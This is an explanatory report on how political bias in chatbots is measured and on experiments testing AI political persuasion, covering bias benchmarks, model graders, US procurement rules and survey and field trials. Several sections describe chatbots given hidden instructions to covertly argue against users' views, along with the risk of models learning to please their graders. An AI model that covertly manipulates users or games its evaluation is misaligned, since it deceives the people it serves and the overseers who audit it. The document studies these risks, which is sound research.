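Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal of "political even-handedness", which means treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as one about Democratic and one about Republican health care policy. A grader compares the two answers, and the pair scores badly if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets bullet points.

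The test combines 150 topics with 9 kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about research, which gives 1,350 pairs. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the tasks represent common ways people might ask Claude for help. IssueBench, by contrast, took its templates from real user messages.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness and recorded how often models acknowledged opposing arguments and how often they refused to answer.

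| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledges opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | At most 31% | At most 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | At most 31% | At most 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic describes the top four as similarly even-handed. If each score is the share of prompt pairs that passed, the 3-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet is larger than the roughly 1.6 points that chance in the choice of prompts would usually produce. But the models ran under different conditions, which could easily matter more. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, and Claude's included instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's scores therefore describe something closer to the finished chatbot than GPT-5's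 89%, which describes the model alone.

The even-handedness score does not show which side got the worse answers. A model that agreed with whatever each user believed could also score high, because it would help both sides equally. A higher percentage on the second measure is not always better, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's arguments in it.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

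OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) defines bias through five faults that a grader can look for in a single answer:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint on political grounds
- amplifying the political slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- emphasizing one side where several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for only one
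- declining a political question without a valid reason

A model that agreed with everyone would do badly on this test, because it would keep amplifying users' views and offering opinions.

OpenAI's test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. OpenAI took the topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased).

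The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity scored above zero. A score of zero may therefore be unachievable, so a model's score has to be compared with that of the reference answers.

Charged liberal questions pushed the models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones. The cause could be the models or the questions, which are not exact opposites. The charged liberal question about the US border is why the country funds a policy while children die, and the charged conservative one is why it does not use the military. Anthropic's method controls for such differences better because it uses matched requests.

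OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure reveals little about political ones. If 0.5% of responses were political, for instance, a rate of 0.01% overall would mean that

0.01% ÷ 0.5% = 2%

of the political responses showed bias. The test also leaves out web search, which many voters' questions depend on.

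Both companies have since released newer models, so their definitions and methods are now more useful than these scores.

### One question and three kinds of neutrality

Neutrality can mean treating two sides equally, keeping the model's own opinions out, or following the evidence. Suppose ten sound studies have examined whether rent control reduces the supply of rented homes, and eight found that it does while two found that it does not. One user asks a chatbot what research supports the claim that rent control reduces supply, and another asks what research supports the claim that it does not. The table shows four ways the chatbot could answer them.

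| What the chatbot does | Equal treatment | No opinion of its own | Fidelity to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes two studies to each user, at equal length | Passes | Passes | Fails, because it hides which way most studies point |
| Describes eight studies to one user and two to the other, and tells both about the split | Fails on a strict reading | Passes | Passes |
| Does the same, and adds that cities should not adopt rent control | Fails on a strict reading | Fails | Passes on the studies, though they cannot settle what cities should do |
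| Tells both users that the issue is complex and people disagree | Depends on the grader | Passes | Fails, because it reports no evidence |

The second approach seems best for someone who wants to learn about rent control. It might still do badly on Anthropic's main measure, which is based on whether the evidence is similarly strong on both sides. Under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should also be factually accurate, but the even-handedness score does not measure accuracy. The second approach would probably pass OpenAI's test, since each user asked for one side and got some context.

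OpenAI's rule on one-sided coverage applies only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, so a chatbot doesn't have to balance a fact against a falsehood. The company decides which viewpoints are legitimate when it writes the grader's instructions. A view supported by two sound studies out of ten is probably legitimate, but people will disagree about a view supported by none.

A chatbot can reduce the conflict between truth and balance by separating facts from values. On rent control, it can report that most studies find a fall in the supply of rental housing, then set out both views on whether security for existing tenants is worth that loss. This does not help where people disagree about the facts themselves, as many do about election fraud.

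### Models as graders

In both tests, the grader came from the same company as some of the models it graded. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) examine four assumptions behind the use of model graders: that a model can stand in for human judges, that it is a capable evaluator, that it lets evaluators work on a larger scale, and that it saves money. They reviewed existing research and ran no new experiment.

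Researchers usually defend the first assumption by showing that a model's scores correlate with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues reply that the human scores may not be valid either. One of their examples is SummEval, a popular set of human ratings of news summaries. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated each from 1 to 5 on qualities including fluency. Later researchers who checked model graders against these ratings used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and some changed or omitted the definition of fluency. A correlation between the two sets of scores is therefore weak evidence that both measure fluency.

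Agreement between a model grader and human raters can also hide errors they share. Suppose that 20 of 100 pairs of political answers are subtly slanted, but the human raters, who mostly hold similar political views, notice only 8 of them. A model grader trained on text and ratings from similar people flags the same 8. The model then agrees with the raters on all 100 pairs, and both sets of ratings put the share of slanted pairs at 8% when it is actually 20%. Adding raters with different politics might reveal the error, but adding more of the same kind would not.

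There is more direct evidence against the second assumption. Studies cited by Chehbouni and colleagues found that model graders often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and that their scores can depend on the order or length of the answers. In one study, small changes to the text led safety graders to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. In a political example from the LessWrong post *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a grader went against its instructions by marking an answer about Taiwan's universities as more biased because the answer was critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

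Another problem with grading at scale is that model graders tend to give higher scores to answers from their own family of models. Developers also use model graders in training. OpenAI built its evaluation both to train and to test its models, so a model could learn to score well with the grader without seeming any less biased to users. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that model graders are usually cheaper than people. But they compare these graders to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small tasks, which researchers also welcomed as cheap and scalable before the quality of its data declined.

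#### How well Anthropic's graders agreed

Anthropic checked for some of these problems by having other models grade a sample. Sonnet 4.5's judgements of whether a pair was even-handed matched those of Claude Opus 4.1 in 94% of cases and those of GPT-5 in 92%. The ranking also offers some reassurance, since a grader strongly biased towards its own model family would not have put Gemini and Grok above Claude.

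Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance, because most pairs pass. If each grader passed about 90% of pairs, the average of the six models' scores, Cohen's kappa would be only about 0.56, as it was for the two graders who agreed on 92 of 100 answers about voting.

Anthropic also correlated the scores that different graders gave to the models. For even-handedness, the correlation between the scores given by Sonnet and GPT-5 was 0.86. With only six models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1.

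The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people had different perspectives, while Claude failed such pairs. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both sides got useful answers but one was clearly more persuasive. These disagreements concern the definition of even-handedness, so more repetitions would not resolve them. Anthropic could resolve them by stating in the grading instructions whether two evasive answers, or one evasive answer and one neutral one, count as equal treatment.

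When people graded pairs in a similar evaluation, they agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic correctly concludes that models are more consistent graders, but consistency only measures reliability. If a Democrat and a Republican disagree about whether two answers treat their parties equally, their disagreement is information about how the chatbot comes across. Chehbouni and colleagues make this point about contested tasks in general.

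### How Democrats and Republicans rate slant

Another approach is to ask the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 models to prompts on 30 political topics. The respondents made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each.

Democrats as well as Republicans saw nearly all the leading models as slanted to the left. When researchers told the models to be neutral, the answers became more ambivalent and people rated them as less slanted. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

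Because members of both parties perceived a slant in the same direction, partisan resentment is unlikely to explain the whole result. This could not be checked if the graders' politics were unknown. However, people may also perceive an accurate but unwelcome answer as slanted. Westwood and colleagues think this did not drive their results, because most of their topics involve value judgements that facts cannot settle. They also describe perceived slant as only one of several criteria a company might use.

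User ratings and paired prompts can disagree without either being wrong. A respondent who reads answers to only one prompt cannot tell how the model would have treated the opposite request. A chatbot could score well on Anthropic's paired prompts by writing equally good essays for both sides on request, but still lean left when nobody specifies a side. By contrast, the imaginary chatbot's essays on taxing the rich were balanced by default but slanted when users asked for one side. Evaluators should use voters' ratings to judge whether voters will trust a chatbot, and paired prompts to judge whether it serves them equally.

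### Approximate neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can be fully neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and biases enter through the training data, the algorithms and how people use the system. It also argues that full neutrality would not always be desirable. Fisher and colleagues still conclude that developers should try to get closer to neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that it can be a matter of degree.

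Researchers have proposed eight techniques for making AI more politically neutral, which apply to single answers, whole systems or the range of systems available to the public. For a single answer, a model could decline to respond or set out several reasonable views. Each technique has drawbacks. Declining is safe but unhelpful, and a model that presents several views still has to choose which ones are reasonable.

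The argument that neutrality comes in degrees works well within one definition. Llama 4, at 66%, was clearly further from equal treatment than Gemini, at 97%, though no model reached 100%. The argument works less well across definitions, because a change can bring a chatbot closer to one and further from another. If the rent-control chatbot goes from describing eight studies on one side and two on the other to describing two on each side, it treats the sides more equally but represents the evidence less faithfully. A developer who calls a new model "more neutral" therefore has to say by which definition.

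### "Unbiased AI" in federal contracts

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, turned the two principles into purchasing rules that December.

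The memorandum applies to every language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where compliance is only encouraged. Agencies had to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. They must ask vendors for at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. None of these has to include a test of political bias, although the documents describing models or systems often contain benchmark scores.

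An agency can ask a vendor for more information if it needs to, for instance when the public will use the chatbot. The Office of Management and Budget suggests asking for the system prompt, details of content filters, and the methods and results of any bias evaluation, such as tests with prompt pairs on political topics. It also suggests asking about changes that a reseller made to the model or that the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

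The ban on *intentionally* building in partisan judgements is hard to test because prompt pairs can show that a model treats two parties differently, but not that anyone intended this. System prompts and training records are better evidence of intent, but they show little about how the model behaves.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), which applies the memorandum to that department's contracts, avoids this problem with a different definition. Under its standard clause, a system's default behaviour must not systematically favour or disfavour "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors can test for this, and must do so with prompt pairs where feasible. They must also check compliance every year and give notice of changes likely to affect the system's neutrality. The department can withhold payment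 if a contractor fails to fix a violation in time. An annual check would probably have missed Grok's 16-hour episode in July 2025, so the duty to give notice may matter more.

The word "viewpoint" makes this definition very broad. A model that correctly states who won an election disfavours the viewpoint that the other candidate won, so the clause's truth-seeking requirement can conflict with its neutrality requirement. The law firm Baker Botts found a similar tension in a draft from the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government. The firm added that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure.

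#### The GSA's changes in 2026

The GSA's March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the two principles. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June draft removed that qualification. The June draft also let the government run unannounced tests with its own benchmarks, which it would have to reveal only if it used the results against the contractor. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft.

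The version of the GSA's AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October is milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it removes the ban on building in partisan judgements and most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective on factual questions, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The GSA still plans a formal rulemaking, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

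This wording keeps most of the truth-seeking principle and little of the neutrality principle, which reduces the conflict between them. But the government can still test a model for "bias" and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend its use at any time. A vendor could lose business over a test of something the contract requires only indirectly. The GSA could prevent this by publishing a definition and a few graded examples, even if it kept the test questions secret.

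### The US test of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Most of the evaluation concerned ability and security, but one part measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party positions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models.

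The test used 190 questions that called for free-form answers, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives rates for the newest of the three models, DeepSeek V3.1. Its answers matched party talking points 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was thus about twice the American models' rate in English and at least four times their rate in Chinese, so "four times as many" overstates the difference an English-speaking user of V3.1 would see.

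CAISI used an expanded version of the test on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines the score as the average percentage of party talking points that a model aligns with in its answer to a question. If each question has ten talking points, a score of 10% could mean that every answer aligns with one of them, or that one answer in ten aligns with all of them and the rest align with none. A reader would notice the second pattern much more easily.

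Kimi scored about 26% for alignment with the party in Chinese and 7% in English, and scored low in Spanish and Arabic. NIST warns that the new questions make these scores not directly comparable with the earlier ones, so they do not show that Kimi is twice as aligned with the party in Chinese as DeepSeek V3.1. On the expanded test, Kimi scored about the same in Chinese as R1-0528, an older DeepSeek model.

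NIST's test measures whether a model repeats the party's talking points, although NIST calls the results a measure of censorship. A model that refused every question about Taiwan would be heavily censored but score zero, because it would repeat no talking points. AI Watchman counts refusals, so it would detect that model but miss one that answered with the party's view. An evaluator interested in censorship needs both measures.

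The test suits its purpose, since the administration had told CAISI to look for foreign influence in Chinese models. It does not test neutrality in general, because it does not measure whether American models repeat the US government's positions, which a buyer in Brazil or India might also want to know.

### The case for publishing the tests

Anthropic argues that a shared standard for measuring political bias would benefit the AI industry and its customers. It has released its prompts and grading instructions so that others can repeat and improve the test, and it acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. OpenAI hopes its post will help others build evaluations and hold the company to its principles. The post gives sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, so readers can debate OpenAI's definition of bias but cannot repeat the test.

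The companies also have commercial reasons to publish. Anthropic released its test during the administration's campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted, and Claude scored higher than GPT-5. Chehbouni and colleagues think it may be time to stop relying on companies to evaluate the products they sell. This conflict of interest is a good reason to want independent tests. It is also a reason to want companies to publish theirs, because outsiders can then rerun Anthropic's test with another grader or give GPT-5 a system prompt.

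A stronger objection is that developers can train their models on published prompts. Secret tests like those in the GSA's June draft avoid this, but a vendor cannot easily challenge a test it has not seen. An independent body could address both problems by publishing its definition of neutrality, its grading rules and half of its prompts, and replacing the secret half every few months. If a model did much better on the published half, its developer would probably have trained it on those prompts.

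## Measuring political persuasion in survey experiments and in everyday use

A chatbot can fail every neutrality test without changing anyone's mind, so researchers measure persuasion through experiments on people. In the usual experiment, one conversation with a persuasive chatbot changes opinions more than political advertising typically does. A field experiment released in November 2026 hid the persuasion within eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use and found an effect about a tenth as large as that of a single open attempt at persuasion.

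### The standard experiment

Researchers recruit participants through a website that pays people to take surveys. Each participant rates their agreement with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly divides the participants into two groups. One group discusses the statement with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The other, the control group, has no conversation or chats about something harmless. Everyone then rates their agreement again.

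Because chance alone decides who is in which group, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot:

effect = average agreement in the persuasion group − average agreement in the control group

If the averages are 60 and 50, the effect is 10 points. Everyone may have moved a little, and many may still be on the side where they started, so a 10-point effect does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

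The result also depends on what the control group does. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared four chatbots with a video on an unrelated subject and with a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate. The first comparison shows whether the chatbots persuade at all. The second is harder to interpret because the format differs as well as the persuader. If a chatbot persuades more people than the advocate's video, that does not establish that it argues better than a person would in conversation.

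### What makes a chatbot persuasive

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments of this kind in Britain, with 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but an online summary that uses the paper's title in Science, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives 42,357. The larger figure is the total across the three experiments, so it may count some people more than once.

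The models moved opinions by an average of 8.3 points out of 100 when their only instruction was "Be as persuasive as you can". The table shows how much various changes added to this effect.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
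| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |
| A conversation in place of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.9 |

Personal information added less to persuasion than anything else in the table, although many people worry that chatbots will tailor their arguments to each voter. The result for draft replies is more worrying, because that method made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. A propagandist would therefore not need a leading company's model.

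The successful methods all relied on information. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The later version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under other instructions.

Those extra claims were less reliable. A model grader, whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the later GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the instruction to use facts and 78% without it. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining everything that made a chatbot persuasive. Such a chatbot would move opinions by 15.9 points, and 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition. It would also make many more claims, so the number of inaccurate ones per conversation rises faster than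 these percentages suggest:

Average condition: 5.6 claims × 0.160 ≈ 0.9 inaccurate claims

Most persuasive condition: 22.1 claims × 0.297 ≈ 6.6 inaccurate claims

The falsehoods look more like a side effect of saying so much than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

### Votes and petitions

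Opinions about candidates are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. Similar experiments took place in Canada and Poland, and in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

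Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is rough because someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a 100-point scale will usually still vote the same way. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

A more basic question is whether attitudes predict what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

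The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this alone is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. The evidence is stronger for arguing with facts, which was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but, in the second experiment, the worst of eight for getting signatures.

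Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who did. An experiment that measures only opinions can therefore miss a chatbot's ability to get existing supporters to act. Such an experiment has poor predictive validity if the outcome of interest is action.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

All of these experiments guarantee that a political conversation takes place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when it has to arise on its own. They worried that a company could do quietly what Grok's changed instructions did clumsily in May 2025.

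Researchers built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features, and emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of use, they randomly assigned 3,160 users to three groups for the next eight weeks. One group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. Another 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey. The remaining 1,422 got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.

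The chatbot had secret instructions to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, then explain basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and if no natural opening arose, it was not to mention basic income. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits into everyday conversations about money and work.

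The reported effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers differ from one another. One standard deviation here is about 1.4 points on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on the scale. The single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. On a yes-or-no version of one question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21.

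The covert effect is small and could be close to zero (95% confidence interval: 0.000 to 0.069). None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect. Even the upper end of the interval is about a fifth of the overt effect.

#### Intention to treat

Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Velez and colleagues kept them in the comparison, so 0.034 is an intention-to-treat estimate, which measures the effect of *assigning* people to a treatment, whether or not they receive it. Dropping these people would have biased the comparison, because people who ask a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from those who ask about gardening. The intention-to-treat estimate is also more useful, since a company that changes its chatbot's instructions cannot choose what users talk about.

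The figure of 60% makes it possible to check whether the covert effect was small only because many people missed the message. If those who heard it had moved as much as people in the overt conversation, and the rest had not moved at all, the effect would have been

0.36 × 0.60 ≈ 0.22

The observed effect was less than a sixth of that. Dividing it by the share who heard the message gives the effect per person reached:

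0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.06

Velez and colleagues make a stricter version of this calculation, counting only people with whom the chatbot argued its assigned side. The secret instructions raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points among those who completed the final survey, which gives an estimated effect of 0.068. By either calculation, a person who received the covert message moved about a fifth as much as one in the overt conversation, or less. Incomplete exposure therefore reduced the effect by a factor of two at most, while the weakness of the covert message reduced it by a factor of five or six.

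#### Why the dose was weak

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations, or about twice per person in eight weeks. When the policy came up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The covert chatbot also often hedged its arguments against basic income by describing the policy's benefits before expressing doubts.

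Timing probably matters too. People in the overt group answered the questions immediately after their conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have seen the last mention of basic income three weeks earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect here faded at a similar rate, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, only about twice the covert effect per person reached.

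The data provide some support for this. Among people who had had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, or 0.14 per person reached. Velez and colleagues warn that these people selected themselves through their use of the chatbot, so the comparison is no longer fully random. They had planned a second survey four weeks later to see how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Unfortunately, this meant they also didn't measure how much of the overt effect remained.

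They also report that more exposure did not produce more persuasion, but this is weak evidence because the experiment was too small to detect the difference one would expect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, yet their views moved no further. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third.

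### How far the result reaches

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that persuasive AI poses to democracies. Their study's design supports this conclusion because it made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. The researchers chose a policy on which people's views are easy to change. They also paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, which created more opportunities for persuasion than lighter use would.

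After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across basic income, so the researchers added a daily economics story and a set of suggested topics to the platform's home page. All groups got the same additions, so the comparison between them is still fair. But the 60% figure overstates how many people would come across the topic in ordinary use. At the earlier pace, reaching it would have taken another 11 weeks.

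Other features of the study made the chatbot less persuasive than a determined company could make it. Velez and colleagues limited the chatbot to one mention per conversation, and a second model deleted closing paragraphs that sounded forced. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, although Hackenburg and colleagues found that training can make a model more persuasive. Participants had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive information, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

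A company could also slant every political answer, which would give it more chances to persuade than slanting answers about a single policy. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues of any kind. Participants in the covert group averaged 65 conversations in eight weeks. At the 5.75% rate, nearly four of these would touch on such topics, whereas basic income came up in about two. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could detect a slant in all political answers more easily.

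Many political conversations with AI leave little room for argument. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 89.5% of users' messages on political matters involve looking for information, writing or working with documents. A user who wants help with a benefits form may not notice a remark about welfare policy, though someone who asks what a party stands for may be more likely to notice one.

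#### People who ask about politics

The main experiment provides the least evidence about people who seek out political conversations. The average effect was 0.034, but the effect could be much larger in a small group, such as people who use chatbots for election information. Someone who asks a chatbot which party to vote for has invited it to influence them. Velez and colleagues expect such people to be politically engaged and therefore hard to persuade. That is plausible for partisans, but less so for an undecided voter looking for advice on a school board race.

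A shorter test in the same project, with 4,423 participants, is more relevant to this group. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues secretly told the chatbot either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account, and then paid participants to discuss the subject with it. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the main experiment. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and to 0.03, no longer statistically significant, after nine. The researchers did not preregister this test, and social media is not an election issue. Still, the result suggests that hidden instructions can persuade users reasonably well once they have raised the topic.

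The main experiment also measured only opinions, so it cannot show whether a covert chatbot could get supporters to sign, donate or vote. Even a small average effect can matter in a close race. If half of voters used a chatbot that moved 1% of those users from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by one percentage point. The experiment's results are compatible with a shift of that size and with no shift at all.

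#### Whether users would notice

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 each). Velez and colleagues argue that this would hurt a company commercially. However, the covert group sent about as many messages as the others. Participants were paid by the week to use the chatbot, so the experiment could hardly show whether dissatisfied users would leave. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that suspicion of bias also makes chatbots less persuasive.

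The experiment is good evidence that occasional hidden remarks about one minor policy have little effect, but much weaker evidence about covert persuasion in general.

### Problems that trials with chatbots share

Some of these difficulties affect any trial that gives people a chatbot. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run human uplift studies, which measure how access to AI changes people's performance at a task, such as programming or laboratory biology. Persuasion experiments have the same structure but measure changes in opinion instead of performance. Paskov and colleagues sorted the experts' concerns into nine problems and linked each to the kind of validity it threatens.

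The experts regard only one of the nine, intervention fidelity, as specific to language models. Intervention fidelity is whether participants receive the treatment that the design specifies. A developer can update a model in the middle of a trial, and the two versions of GPT-4o show that an update can add 3.5 points of persuasion. Velez and colleagues left their instructions unchanged for eight weeks, but the new features on the home page changed how often the instructions took effect. The experts recommend that developers keep fixed versions of models available to researchers.

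Control groups are a growing problem because people now use AI for much of what they do. A participant in the control group can go home and discuss the same issue with another chatbot. The reverse problem occurs when a trial compares AI with a way of working that hardly anyone still uses, which affects what researchers can conclude about the real world.

Participants' expectations can also distort results. People rated the overt chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than the control group's chatbot. They answered the same three questions just before and just after the conversation, so some may have changed their answers because they could tell what the researchers were looking for. If so, the overt chatbot's true effect is below 0.36, and the gap between the two methods is smaller than it appears.

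The uplift studies that the experts discussed had a median of 110 participants. With two groups of 55 and no statistical adjustments, the margin of error is about ±0.37 standard deviations. A trial of that size could easily miss the overt effect and would almost certainly miss the covert one. Velez and colleagues could measure such a small effect with 2,566 people partly because they had asked everyone about basic income several times beforehand, which let them remove much of the variation between people.

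One proposed solution is to use natural experiments and phased rollouts. To measure persuasion, a company could give a new model to a random half of its users first and survey both halves afterwards. This would avoid having to pay people to talk about politics. The company would have to cooperate, though, and only one of the 16 experts worked for an AI company.

### Whether people end up better informed

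People who change their opinion may be better or worse informed than before. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge directly in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* summarizes the results. In a survey of 2,499 adults around the British general election of 2024, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their vote.

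In the trials, 2,858 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of the four subjects with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. This held even when the chatbot was instructed to be more persuasive. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey likewise found no substantive difference between ChatGPT and Google in what Americans learned about crime rates and vaccine safety.

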